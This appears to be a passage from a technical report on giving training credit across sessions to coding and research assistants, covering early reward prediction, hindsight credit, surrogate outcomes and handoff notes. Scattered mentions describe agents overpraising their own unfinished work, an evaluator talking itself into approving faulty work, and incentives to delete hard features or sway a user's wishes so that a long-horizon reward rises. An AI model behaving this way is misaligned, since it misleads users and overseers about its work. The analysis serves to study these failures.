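By the time an outcome arrives, the model has also changed. With an update every five hours, Composer would go through nine or ten versions between Monday and Wednesday evening, and about 190 in the 40 days that a changed line typically lasted in Rahman and colleagues' data. Jackson and colleagues value their short cycle partly because the model being trained is the same, or almost the same, as the one that produced the data. They expect older data to make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the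 point where it helps.

The standard correction multiplies each old result by the new model's probability of taking the same action, divided by the old model's probability. This ratio becomes unstable over long texts. If the new model finds each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and one old session would outweigh the rest of the batch. Developers can cap the ratio, but this introduces some bias. Correcting only Monday's actions also fails to account for how their value depends on the model used on Tuesday. A note that the old model didn't use on Tuesday might be very useful to a new model that reads it.

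### Predicting the result early

A system can avoid the wait by estimating the final reward from unfinished work. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents with a method called Contextual Early Reward. A judge model reads the first part of each attempt and scores it against a weighted list of criteria, such as whether the agent reproduced the fault before editing anything. Suppose that criterion has weight 3 and the only other one, checking for regressions, has weight 1. An attempt that meets only the first scores 3/4.

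For training, the method works as follows:

1. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares old attempts at a task whose test results are known, and writes criteria that separate the good from the bad.
2. The researchers adjust the weights until the scores agree with the test results as often as possible.
3. The model in training makes a group of new attempts, and each stops after 40 turns.
4. The judge scores the group. If it can't tell the attempts apart, the system discards them and samples again.
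5. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average.

The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities of success. If the judge overrates every attempt in the group by the same amount, subtracting the group's average removes the error.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B in this way on 250 tasks in each of three data splits. It solved 51.6% of the test tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts and real test results, and the training used 52.7% fewer tokens. This 1.9-point difference is small, and the reported error margins don't include variation between training runs. During training, the judge's ranking of two attempts agreed with the real tests in 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues conclude that the judge's rankings and the real test results are not interchangeable.

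The researcher's project would be harder for two reasons. First, the method's criteria came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, already finished and tested, and nobody has done the researcher's project before. Another version of the method, for choosing among attempts after training, uses lessons from related tasks. But in preliminary training experiments, where a relatively weak model wrote the criteria, criteria borrowed this way didn't work as well as the real tests. Second, early prediction worked because the agents rarely abandoned a wrong first idea about the cause of a fault. A person might well abandon one overnight, and the method hasn't been tested on that because all the tasks came from a benchmark without users.

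### Looking back from the result

Hindsight methods still wait for the result, but use it to divide the credit more finely. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call their version HCAPO. In theory, the credit for an action depends on the ratio

ρ = h(action | situation, final result) / π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability that the policy would take the action, and h is the probability that it took the action given the outcome. A ratio above 1 means that the action is more likely given the success, so the action probably contributed.

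To estimate h, Tan and colleagues put the successful ending into the model's prompt and have it recompute the probability of each action it took. They replace π, which they consider intractable, with the average of these hindsight scores over the attempt. If three actions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and dividing each score by it gives ratios of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. They multiply each ratio by the discounted final reward, normalize the result, and add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In a successful attempt, they set any negative adjustment to zero.

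A 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it rose from 66.1% to 73.8%, and the agent needed about six steps instead of eight. The extra scoring took 8.3% of the training time. GiGPO, an existing method that groups attempts passing through the same state, did almost as well, with 90.8% and 72.8%. Much of the gain therefore seems available to any method that credits single steps.

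Replacing π with an average means an action can score highly because it was always likely, whether or not it helped. Opening a file, for example, is likely in almost any successful session. The score also depends on what the model associates with success. If the model doesn't associate handoff notes with success, adding Wednesday's good outcome to the prompt won't raise the probability it assigns to Monday's note. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's reasoning ability, and that a prompt containing the ending differs from anything the agent sees while working. Their tests didn't involve people or work carried over between sessions.

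### Short-term stand-ins

Economists and medical researchers have faced the same delay for decades. A cancer trial may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe, and the early measure is then called a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one number, the average long-term outcome among people with the same early results and background. They estimate it from older data in which both the early and the late results are known, then use it to judge a new treatment by its early results alone. This works under three assumptions:

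- Nothing hidden affects both who gets the treatment and how they do (random assignment guarantees this).
- The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates.
- The surrogates predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new.

Athey and colleagues tested the idea on a job-training programme in California with 36 quarters of follow-up. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and estimated them using data from three other sites. Their estimate from six quarters of early results came close to the true nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller.

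Monday's rating would be a bad surrogate for the outcome of the researcher's project. Suppose that in past projects, each extra point on Monday came with 1.5 extra points over the whole project, because easy projects go well throughout. Documentation lowers Monday's rating by 0.2, so the index predicts a loss of 0.3, but the true effect is a gain of 0.8. The second assumption fails because the note helps the later sessions without raising Monday's rating. Adding Tuesday's rating to the index would probably correct the sign of the prediction, since documentation raises that rating by 0.5, but it would mean waiting another day.

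Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how it can arise even when the second assumption holds, if something unobserved affects both the early and the late results. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that the strong conditions commonly assumed "almost always fail in practice".

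Online companies use surrogates anyway, often with good results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from 14 days of data with those from 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments, and about 95% agreed. But the reported detection rates were only 79% and 65% for changes that the 63-day data would have justified launching.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 specialists, mostly from online platforms. They thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, but that one exception was changes to the quality of content. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Monday's documentation resembles that exception because it has a small early drawback and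 a later benefit, so the general rule is not very reassuring here.

A surrogate can also guide which actions to take, which is closer to training. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to choose which customers a company should target to increase revenue after 18 months. Optimizing for early revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, while the surrogate's estimate from the first month of data was close to the measured long-term effect. This is encouraging, but an assistant has far more ways than a targeting rule to raise the surrogate without improving the outcome, as Composer did with its questions.

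Surrogates are the only one of the three remedies with evidence from real people over months or years, and those people were jobseekers, viewers and customers. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may pose a similar problem when a company changes the model or its instructions. None of these studies followed people working with an assistant on a project across sessions.

### How far the episode now reaches

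Suppose the developer scores each session by K, the share of its edits still in place 30 days later. The software still starts a new log each day, but the update to Monday's actions is now g₁K, and K depends on what happens to Monday's edits over the next 30 days. If tests written on Monday stop the researcher from breaking the code on Wednesday, K rises and training reinforces writing those tests. *Scheming AIs* defines the length of the incentivized episode by which consequences the updates respond to, so Monday's episode now lasts 30 days. Scoring by K therefore removes the session cut, even though each log still covers one day.

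The longer episode includes only the consequences that affect K. If Monday's code makes the researcher's work much harder on Wednesday but the lines stay in place, that difficulty has no effect on training. K also rises if the code is too tangled for anyone to risk changing, or if the assistant talks the researcher out of wanting something different. The incentive to change what the researcher wants grows with the horizon.

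The remedies extend the episode by different amounts. Hindsight credit extends it to the date of the final result, and a surrogate that includes Tuesday's rating extends it to Tuesday. An early prediction made on Monday evening leaves the incentivized episode at one day, because Wednesday has not yet happened.

To find out whether training has a session cut, a developer needs to check the time of the last observation that counts toward each session's reward. At Cursor, that time will come later as users begin to return after hours instead of minutes, even if the software still divides work into sessions the same way.

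## Handoff quality and how it is measured

Many other things affect a delayed outcome before it arrives, so the contribution of a handoff note written on Monday is hard to isolate. A developer can judge the handoff itself much sooner. On Tuesday morning, the assistant may resume the work quickly or spend the first hour working out what happened on Monday, and the developer can count the steps it takes to get going.

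### What a later session needs

Monday's code shows what the tool does now, but not what the assistant tried and dropped or why the researcher wanted the tool to work that way. A full handoff includes five things.

| What to pass on | A possible line in Monday's note |
|---|---|
| State of the work | Loading and cleaning work; merging the two survey files is half done |
| Failed attempts, with reasons | Matching participants by email fails because some share an address |
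| Evidence for claims | All 14 cleaning tests passed on the final version |
| Open decisions | The researcher hasn't decided whether to drop incomplete questionnaires |
| The brief, with reasons | Charts must work in black and white because the funder prints the report |

The brief records the user's goals for the project at a stated time. It should include the reasons for the user's instructions, because circumstances change. For example, a user might ask for grey charts because the funder reads reports on paper. If the funder starts reading them on screen, an assistant that knows the reason can ask in a later session whether the charts should still be grey, instead of continuing to make them that way.

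Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a handoff because they add nothing to the finished product. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a solver that predicts statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. He warns that without a record of failures, later sessions will repeat the same dead ends. His two-sentence sample entry names a numerical method that couldn't cope with the equations, gives the reason, and names its replacement.

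Claims in a handoff note need evidence because agents are poor judges of their own work. Anthropic found that they tend to praise it even when a person can see that it is mediocre. In one test, an agent working alone built a program for making video games. The program looked finished, but in play mode the characters didn't respond to input. If a handoff note had listed play mode as done, the next session would probably have moved on. A line that names the check and its result is more useful, because the next session can run the check again.

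### Three recipients

The next session may use the same model, which will tend to repeat the earlier session's mistakes because it has lost the context but kept the same tendencies. Slides from UT Austin give an example in which students on Windows can't run a build command, and the agent responds with the line of code that causes the fault. Fixing the problem takes 40 minutes, including one wrong repair. Two days later, in a new session, the agent writes the same line again. A note for the same model should concentrate on places where the obvious approach is wrong.

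A different model or a colleague may take over instead, and may not be able to see the note. Some assistants keep a memory on the user's computer, where a second agent or a colleague with a fresh copy of the project can't read it. The UT Austin slides distinguish personal preferences, which can stay private, from project facts, and put current project guidance in a shared file alongside the code.

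The third recipient is the user. The researcher remembers Monday's conversation and knows the tool's purpose better than any note could convey it, but may never have read the code. A programmer writing on slhck.info (2026) calls context the limiting factor in long projects with agents, "both for the model and for me". A list of changed files and test commands suits a model but won't help the researcher much, because they need to know what works and what they still have to decide.

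### An experiment with interrupted tasks

Developers can train models to write better notes, but they first need to know what a note is worth to whoever receives it. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured this for one coding agent taking over from another. They use "handoff debt" to mean the extra effort that a successor spends because the handoff left out something it needed. Their experiment had five steps:

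1. An agent running on the model Qwen3.6-27B started each of 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. The tasks came from the difficulty bands of 15 minutes to 1 hour and 1 to 4 hours.
2. The researchers interrupted the work at up to three points: after the first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed an edit, and after the first edit that followed a failed test. This gave 75, 75 and 31 handoffs, or 181 in all.
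3. They froze the files at each point.
4. A successor received the original task, the frozen files and one of four views of the earlier work.
5. The benchmark's official tests decided whether the successor had solved the task.

The "repository only" view contained the files and no history. The "raw trace" added the log of everything the first agent had done and seen. The "summary notes" were free prose that a model wrote from that log. The "structured notes" had fixed fields, and software filled in facts such as the changed files and the last test command. A model filled in the rest, including the work completed, remaining uncertainty, changes that might need undoing and a recommended next action.

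Three open models acted as successors: Qwen again, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Each model took over four times at each of 181 points, once per view, for a total of 724 takeovers.

This design comes close to the controlled reruns in Zhang's definition of credit. The difference between the views measures the note's contribution, given the code that came with it, but the design can't measure the value of the code itself. If the developer applied it to the researcher's project, it would measure the value of Monday's note but not of Monday's tests, because every run would include the tests among its frozen files.

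Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved, the median number of agent events (model actions and tool responses), and the median number of prompt tokens the model processed over the whole takeover.

| View | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4%; 99; 1.63M | 42.5%; 49; 0.74M | 34.3%; 175; 3.94M |
| Raw trace | 52.5%; 41; 0.81M | 49.2%; 21; 0.30M | 49.2%; 73; 1.66M |
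| Summary notes | 51.4%; 53; 0.60M | 44.2%; 33; 0.32M | 43.6%; 123; 2.30M |
| Structured notes | 50.8%; 55; 0.66M | 43.6%; 39; 0.32M | 44.8%; 125; 2.30M |

Every view that included some history reduced effort, cutting median events by 20–59% and prompt tokens by 42–63%. The raw trace reduced events the most, but it made the first prompt about nine times longer than either kind of note did (a median of 87,000 characters against about 10,000), and Qwen processed fewer total tokens with notes than with the trace.

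The percentages for events compare the medians of two sets of runs. KC and Budathoki also paired each run with the repository-only run from the same point, which gave smaller reductions. For Gemma with structured notes, the 95% confidence interval for the paired reduction is 1% to 18%, below the headline figure of 20%. The direction of the effect seems reliable, since it held when they repeated 40 of the handoffs three times. They also ran a further experiment with 6,120 takeovers, using all three models as predecessors, and the raw trace reduced median events in all nine model pairings.

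The effect on solved tasks is less certain. Raw traces raised the solved rate by 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Notes raised it by 9.4 to 10.5 points for Devstral, but their gains of 1.1 to 5.0 points for the other two were not statistically significant. The study made nine comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and it treated up to three handoffs from the same task as independent results. Both choices make the smaller gains look more certain than they are, so only Devstral's are convincing.

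### Failed tests and unfinished work

Handoffs were hardest after a failed test. In those 31 handoffs, when the successor had only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 events and Devstral 191, because the files don't show which test failed or why the last edit was made. Raw traces raised the solved rate by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen (four tasks) and 19.4 for Devstral (six tasks), but these counts are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. Gemma solved two fewer tasks with summary notes than with no history.

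In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the first agent had already solved the task before the interruption, and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. These cases account for much of the overall score: of the 84 takeovers that Qwen completed from the files alone, 54 began with a correct solution. In the 110 handoffs where the work was unfinished, successors with only the files solved between 13.6% and 23.6% of the tasks. The best view for each successor raised this to between 23.6% and 28.2%, so successors failed to solve more than 70% of these tasks whatever they received.

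The breakdown also shows that in this experiment, summaries helped Devstral, the weakest successor, mainly by getting it to leave good work alone. It spoiled 14 of the 61 correct solutions when it had only the files, but just one when it had summary notes. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summaries, while only three came from finishing incomplete work. This matters in a long project too, since Tuesday's session can do a lot of damage by rewriting cleaning code that already works.

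The structured notes may have made this easier than it should have been by revealing whether the inherited work was already correct. KC and Budathoki list "handoff state" among the fields that software fills in, and they use the same term for their own label of whether that work was correct. If the field held that label, the note contained something a real predecessor might not have known. The label can't explain the whole effect, because summary notes had no such field and protected Devstral's inherited solutions slightly better.

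No format was best on every task. In one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with the raw trace succeeded. In another, only structured notes worked, because they identified the fault, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first agent's repair. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor that received it failed, while those with a summary or a trace succeeded. KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust a predecessor's wrong interpretation and pursue an unproductive approach because of it, even though every prompt included an instruction to treat the history as evidence to check.

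### Why a success score misses the cost

With structured notes, Gemma solved 79 tasks instead of 77 and processed 57% less text. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would show the two extra tasks but not the reduction in text. Training with GRPO on success alone wouldn't reward that reduction either, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every takeover succeeds, even if one took twice as many steps as another.

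Suppose that a solved task earns a reward of 1, each million prompt tokens subtracts 0.1, and the median takeover is typical. Summary notes then raise Qwen's average reward by about 0.15, with 0.05 from extra solved tasks and 0.10 from saved tokens. The token penalty is arbitrary, but if the developer sets it to zero, the training reward omits two-thirds of this benefit.

The study's effort figures leave out the tokens used to produce the note. A model has to read the log, which takes roughly 20,000 tokens for a typical trace at four characters per token, and then write up to 1,600 more. A summary saved Qwen about a million tokens, so the note saves the project far more than it uses. But under a session cut, Monday's update includes only the tokens used, not the later savings, unless the developer rewards the note when the session ends.

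### What the study leaves out

None of the 2,172 takeovers in the main experiment involved a person, and the goal never changed. Every successor received the original task word for word, with an instruction to treat it as the source of truth. In the researcher's project, the goal may change between Monday and Tuesday, and a note that preserves Monday's brief could then mislead the assistant. The experiment did not test that risk, or whether recording the reasons behind a brief reduces it.

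The tasks were also short, with one handoff each and nobody editing the files in between. A week's project may pass through several notes, each drawing on the one before, and an error in the first could survive into the last. The researchers also arranged for every note to be written, so they did not test whether an assistant would write one unprompted at the end of a session, when it could be finishing something visible instead.

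SWE-bench Verified also has faults. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). In an audit published that February, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Faulty tests may explain part of the low completion rate on unfinished work. Memorized solutions would raise that rate and make notes look less useful, because a model that remembers the answer has little need of a note. Both problems affect the savings in effort less, since every view was tested on the same tasks.

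### Progress files, feature lists and clean commits

Handoff practices have developed faster than methods for measuring handoff quality. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025, drew on the habits of human engineers. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to its tools.

AI Engineer describes the method in a write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff. An initializer agent turns a short request, such as one for a copy of the messaging program Slack, into a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which keeps a history of every change. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. Every later session then follows the same routine:

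1. It finds its working folder and reads the progress file.
2. It runs the start-up script and a quick test, so that it begins from a working program.
3. It picks exactly one feature whose tests don't yet pass.
4. It builds that feature.

Anthropic's team chose JSON for the feature list because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown, though a model could still damage the list. The list records both the features the project requires and the state of the work, so an agent that deletes a difficult feature makes the project look closer to completion.

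Mishra-Sharma used a similar arrangement for his solver. One file held the plan and the design decisions, and Claude could revise it as the work went on. A second file recorded the current status, failed approaches, accuracy tables and known limitations. He recommends telling the agent to commit its work (save it to the Git history) after every meaningful unit, to run the tests before each commit, and never to commit code that breaks a passing test. If a session goes wrong, the next one can return to the last good version.

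The tests still limit how useful these records are. For a while, Claude tested the solver at only one parameter setting, so a line in the progress file about passing tests would have been true but not very informative. Anthropic later added a separate evaluator agent. Before any coding began, it and the coding agent agreed on what "done" would mean, which came to 27 criteria for one stage of the video game program. The evaluator itself needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it found real faults and then convinced itself to approve the work anyway.

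Better models can make some handoffs within a continuous run unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that it was near the limit of its context window, so Anthropic cleared the window at intervals and started a fresh agent from a written handoff. When its engineers ran the same harness on Claude Opus 4.5, the model didn't wrap up early, and Anthropic wrote that the resets had become "dead weight". A handoff from one day to the next is still needed if the software keeps only the saved files overnight.

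Anthropic's engineers also point out that summarizing requires choosing irreversibly what to keep before anyone knows what later work will need. The durable log in their service for long-running agents avoids this problem because the model can fetch parts of it later, such as the events just before a particular action. An assistant with both a short note and a searchable log might get most of the benefit of the raw trace without its enormous first prompt. KC and Budathoki didn't test that combination, and it seems the most useful one to try next.

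### Whether users can resume the work

Mishra-Sharma's account also gives some evidence about handoffs to the user. He isn't a specialist in this kind of solver, and he followed the project largely through its commit history, which he compares to "lab notes from a fast, hyper-literal postdoc". He sometimes read it on his phone, and he learned a surprising amount of the physics by looking up what he didn't recognize.

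Being able to follow the work didn't mean he could have taken it over. He writes that he lacked the expertise to complete the solver himself in any reasonable time, and that Claude spent hours on errors a cosmologist would have spotted at once. A clear record helped him see what Claude had done but didn't give him the knowledge to check it. This is one person's experience of observing a largely autonomous agent. The researcher in the three-day project makes decisions every day and would need more from the record.

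A developer could adapt the Handoff Debt experiment to find out how much more. Researchers would return to a half-finished tool with the files alone, the full log or a note, and the developer would measure how long each took to make a correct change and whether they could name the decisions still open. A model can restart from the same point once for each view, but a person who has read the full log can't forget it. Each researcher could therefore try only one view, so the developer would need many researchers and would have to assign them to views at random.

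## Passing reward back across session boundaries

A good handoff note saves the next session a lot of work, but if credit stops at the session boundary, the assistant gets none of it for writing the note. The most direct fix is to put the note and the later work into one training attempt and give every token in it the same final reward. Several developers already do this within a single task, when a model fills its context window, writes a summary and continues from it.

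### One reward for a chain of contexts

Cursor trains Composer this way, so the model can learn what to keep without detailed instructions. Composer's prompt contains little more than a request to summarize the conversation, while the tuned prompt that Cassano and Rush used for comparison was thousands of tokens long.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) keeps this method and subtracts the group's average reward, but unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so can magnify tiny differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct. In the researcher's project, a quick attempt would get an advantage of +0.1 instead of +1 if only Monday's rating counted, and a documented attempt would get +0.4 if the whole project counted. Training with a session cut would still wrongly favour the quick approach, but the model would learn it more slowly.

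*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the shared reward to agents that search the web with a context window of 32,000 tokens. When the window is nearly full, a separate model summarizes the search, and the agent restarts from the original question and the summary. A search with two summaries becomes three training segments. GRPO computes one advantage for the whole search, based on whether the final answer is right. ReSum copies that advantage to all three segments, so the first gets full credit for an answer that came much later.

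The summaries don't improve in this training, because the separate model's weights stay fixed. The agent can only learn to collect material that summarizes well and to reason from the summary it gets back. Averaged over three sizes of agent and three benchmarks, the trained agents answered 27.7% of questions correctly on the first try. Agents trained with ordinary GRPO, without summaries, answered 25.4% when given the same summaries at test time. The 2.4-point gain is modest and varied from −0.6 to +5.2 across the nine comparisons. Training took about 1.5 times as long, mainly because long searches no longer stopped early.

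### When the summaries also learn

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train the coding model to write its own summaries as well as code. They first tested how much summaries matter by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the coder and changing only the summarizer. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the coder solved 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. The best and worst summarizers differed by 13 solved tasks, even though the coder needed only about one summary per task.

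Wu and colleagues found a larger effect in a similar comparison. Their smallest agent answered 27.5% of questions on GAIA, a test of multi-step research, when one model wrote the summaries and 40.5% when another did. In both comparisons, some of the benefit may come from a stronger summarizer solving part of the problem. The template in *CompactionRL*, for example, has room for important decisions and a suggested next step.

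Li and colleagues then trained two models in several ways and tested each version with summaries switched on. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of command-line tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | SWE-bench, GLM-4.5-Air | Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 21.3 |
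| Single contexts only | 48.2 | 62.5 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
| Chains; summaries get no credit | 54.5 | 64.5 | 12.4 | 21.7 |
| Chains; summaries share the reward | 56.0 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 26.2 |

The third row nearly isolates the value of rewarding the summary. The work before and after each summary still gets the final reward, but the update skips the summary's own tokens. On SWE-bench, most of the improvement appears without crediting the summaries (4.0 of 5.5 points for the smaller model and 4.7 of 6.6 for the larger). The models seem to have learned mainly to work well from a summary. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all the improvement depends on crediting the summaries. Results varied by up to about 3 points between evaluation runs, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the fourth row is best in every column.

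The summaries also grew longer during training when they shared the reward and shorter when they didn't. But this kind of reward doesn't always lengthen summaries. Composer was trained with it too, and its summaries ended up much shorter than those from Cursor's long prompt.

### Length and distance

The weight given to each token mattered as much as the shared reward itself. Suppose a stretch of work has 40,000 tokens and the summary after it has 1,000. If training averages within each stretch and then across stretches, a token in the summary counts 40 times as much as a token in the work, and attempts with more summaries count more than attempts with fewer. Li and colleagues count every token equally. Without equal weighting, GLM-4.5-Air solved only 60.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, about the same as before training.

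The other detail is distance. The software trains each stretch separately, so placing the final reward at the end of every stretch makes an early summary look as if it came just before success. CompactionRL multiplies the advantages in each stretch by

(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later stretches, and λ is a second discount, slightly below 1, that limits the noise from distant events. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9999, 20,000 later tokens would reduce an advantage to about 14% of its size. Leaving out the correction lowered the score from 66.4% to 63.0%. Li and colleagues describe it as an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to pass information between stretches and slow the training down.

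In the researcher's project, the factor would shrink Monday's advantage without changing its sign. The assistant would still learn to document its work, but the final result would affect what it learns from Monday's session less than what it learns from any other.

A version that used a group comparison and gave every token in an attempt the same advantage reached 61.8%. Li and colleagues prefer PPO's critic because it estimates a separate value for the state after each summary. They also trained a model without summaries, using a window twice as large (160,000 tokens). It solved 64.0%, so using summaries worked at least as well as keeping the full history in the window.

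### What a single reward teaches about notes

Li and colleagues tested whether the summaries had improved by having another model grade them from 0 to 5 on 79 tasks. Summaries from the model trained on chains averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 from the model trained on single contexts (95% interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.42). Accuracy about the task's requirements rose most, from 3.67 to 4.00. The final reward did little to improve the record of failures and rejected approaches, which is already easy to leave out of a handoff and whose score rose only from 3.38 to 3.48.

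The weaker summaries had three recurring errors. Some recorded that tests had failed but gave the wrong cause. Some described an old state of the files as the current one. In one case, a summary listed a database failure that a later test had already shown was gone, and the agent kept debugging it until the task failed. Others described the task as complete because the tests passed, although the code still broke a requirement in the user's request. A final reward can discourage this last error only if the final check covers that requirement.

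Even an accurate summary helps only if the model follows it. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent to decide when to summarize, for example after it has found the cause of a fault and before it starts the repair. Before this training, the model rarely did this, even when its instructions set out the rules. Reinforcement learning alone could not fix the problem, because it can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs in some of the model's attempts.

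Zhang and colleagues therefore had a stronger model watch the agent on 379 tasks and correct when it summarized, what it wrote and what it did next. The agent continued from the corrected version each time. The agent's model first learned to imitate 1,052 of these trajectories, then trained with GRPO on task success alone. GRPO gave the same advantage to the decision to summarize, the summary and everything afterwards. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% to 32.2% after imitation and to 39.6% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary improvement at coding probably accounts for some of the gain, but the summaries also contributed, because the final model solved fewer tasks when it ignored them.

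Handoff notes face the same obstacle. If the assistant never writes a note on Monday during training, there is none for Wednesday's reward to reinforce. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by forcing a summary whenever the window is nearly full, and a developer could force a note at the end of every session. This would produce some notes to compare during training, but it wouldn't teach the assistant when to write one.

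### Attempts that inherit different memories

In these chains, all attempts at a task start from the same files and end with the same test. A project also produces results along the way, and by Tuesday the attempts no longer start from the same place. Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant can check the data before analysing it, which adds 0.1 to the rating. Four attempts at the project might give these ratings for Tuesday:

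| Monday's approach | Tuesday's choice | Rating | Rating minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | Check | 0.95 | +0.30 |
| Documented | Don't check | 0.85 | +0.20 |
| Quick | Check | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Quick | Don't check | 0.35 | −0.30 |

Checking helps in both cases, but the update makes not checking more likely because of the second attempt and checking less likely because of the third. The resulting signal, which Yan and colleagues describe as noisy or biased, is only noisy in this example. If the assistant checks equally often after both kinds of Monday, checking gets an average advantage of +0.05 and not checking gets −0.05, so the errors cancel over enough groups. That would take many groups, because the difference inherited from Monday is five times as large as the effect of checking.

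Starting every Tuesday attempt from the same files removes this noise but also removes Monday's credit. Memory-R2, the method that Yan and colleagues propose, combines both kinds of comparison. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model to build a memory from recorded conversations:

1. The model reads a conversation session by session, in small chunks. In one role it picks out facts, and in another it decides whether to insert, update or delete entries in the memory.
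2. It makes 16 attempts at the whole conversation, each with its own memory.
3. A separate, fixed model answers questions from the final memory of each attempt. The data set records which session contains the evidence for each question.
4. A session's global reward is the average score on its own questions, minus a penalty if the memory is too long. Training compares this reward across the 16 attempts.
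5. The system then selects about half of the sessions at random. For each, it loads the memory that one attempt had just before that session and reruns only that session, four times.
6. The fixed model answers the session's questions again, straight after each rerun. Training compares the four results with one another and uses both sets of advantages in one update.

The global reward measures whether a fact from an early session was still usable at the end. The local reruns compare choices from an identical starting point, but they stop when the session ends. They are fairer partly because, like a session cut, they exclude everything that happens later. A rerun that stores a fact in a form that later sessions tend to damage still gets the full local reward, and only the global reward can correct that.

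The reruns add little compute. The model already goes through each session 16 times, and rerunning half the sessions four times each adds an average of two runs per session, or 12.5%.

Training also starts with short histories. The model first learns from 8 sessions of each conversation, then 16, then 32, and each stage starts from the best model of the previous stage. An early mistake in the memory can spoil every later session, so a model that makes many mistakes learns little from a long history.

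### How much each part of Memory-R2 helped

Yan and colleagues trained on only two conversations with 328 questions and tested on seven others. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale up to 100.

| Version | F1 | Evidence missing from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.67 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.62 | 10.2% |
| No gradual lengthening | 24.12 | 46.5% |

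Replacing the method with ordinary GRPO lowered the score by 3 points. The full method's scores varied by about 0.6 between runs, so the difference is probably real. In this experiment, though, lengthening the histories gradually had a much larger effect than changing how credit was divided. When the model trained on 32 sessions from the start, with the same amount of computation, its validation score rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.27, by which time its memory lacked more than 70% of the necessary evidence.

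The method can penalize the wrong session when Tuesday's assistant overwrites a correct note from Monday, which may happen in the researcher's project. A question about how the data marks missing answers belongs to Monday, because Monday's conversation contains the evidence. If Tuesday's assistant deletes that fact from the notes, the fixed model gets the question wrong at the end, and the formulas lower Monday's global reward. Tuesday's own reward doesn't change unless one of its questions needs the same fact. The local rerun of Tuesday doesn't help either, because it scores only Tuesday's questions.

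The blame therefore falls on the session that saved the fact instead of the one that lost it. The memory manager's instructions reduce this problem by forbidding it to delete facts unless something contradicts them. A developer could also correct much of the misplaced blame by scoring each rerun on the questions from all sessions so far.

Labelling the evidence would be harder in a real project. The answer to a question about a conversation is usually in one identifiable place, but when Wednesday's tool works, nobody has a list of which of Monday's decisions made it work.

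### Credit along a chain of memories

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does not need such labels because it records which memories the agent had in its context when it created each new one. If the assistant reads Monday's note while working on Tuesday and then writes a new note, Monday's note becomes a parent of the new one. A memory can have several parents and several descendants.

Each memory also has a value, Q, that helps to decide whether the agent retrieves it again. When the agent finishes a task with reward R, each memory it used gets an error signal:

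δ = R + γQ(new memory) − Q(used memory)

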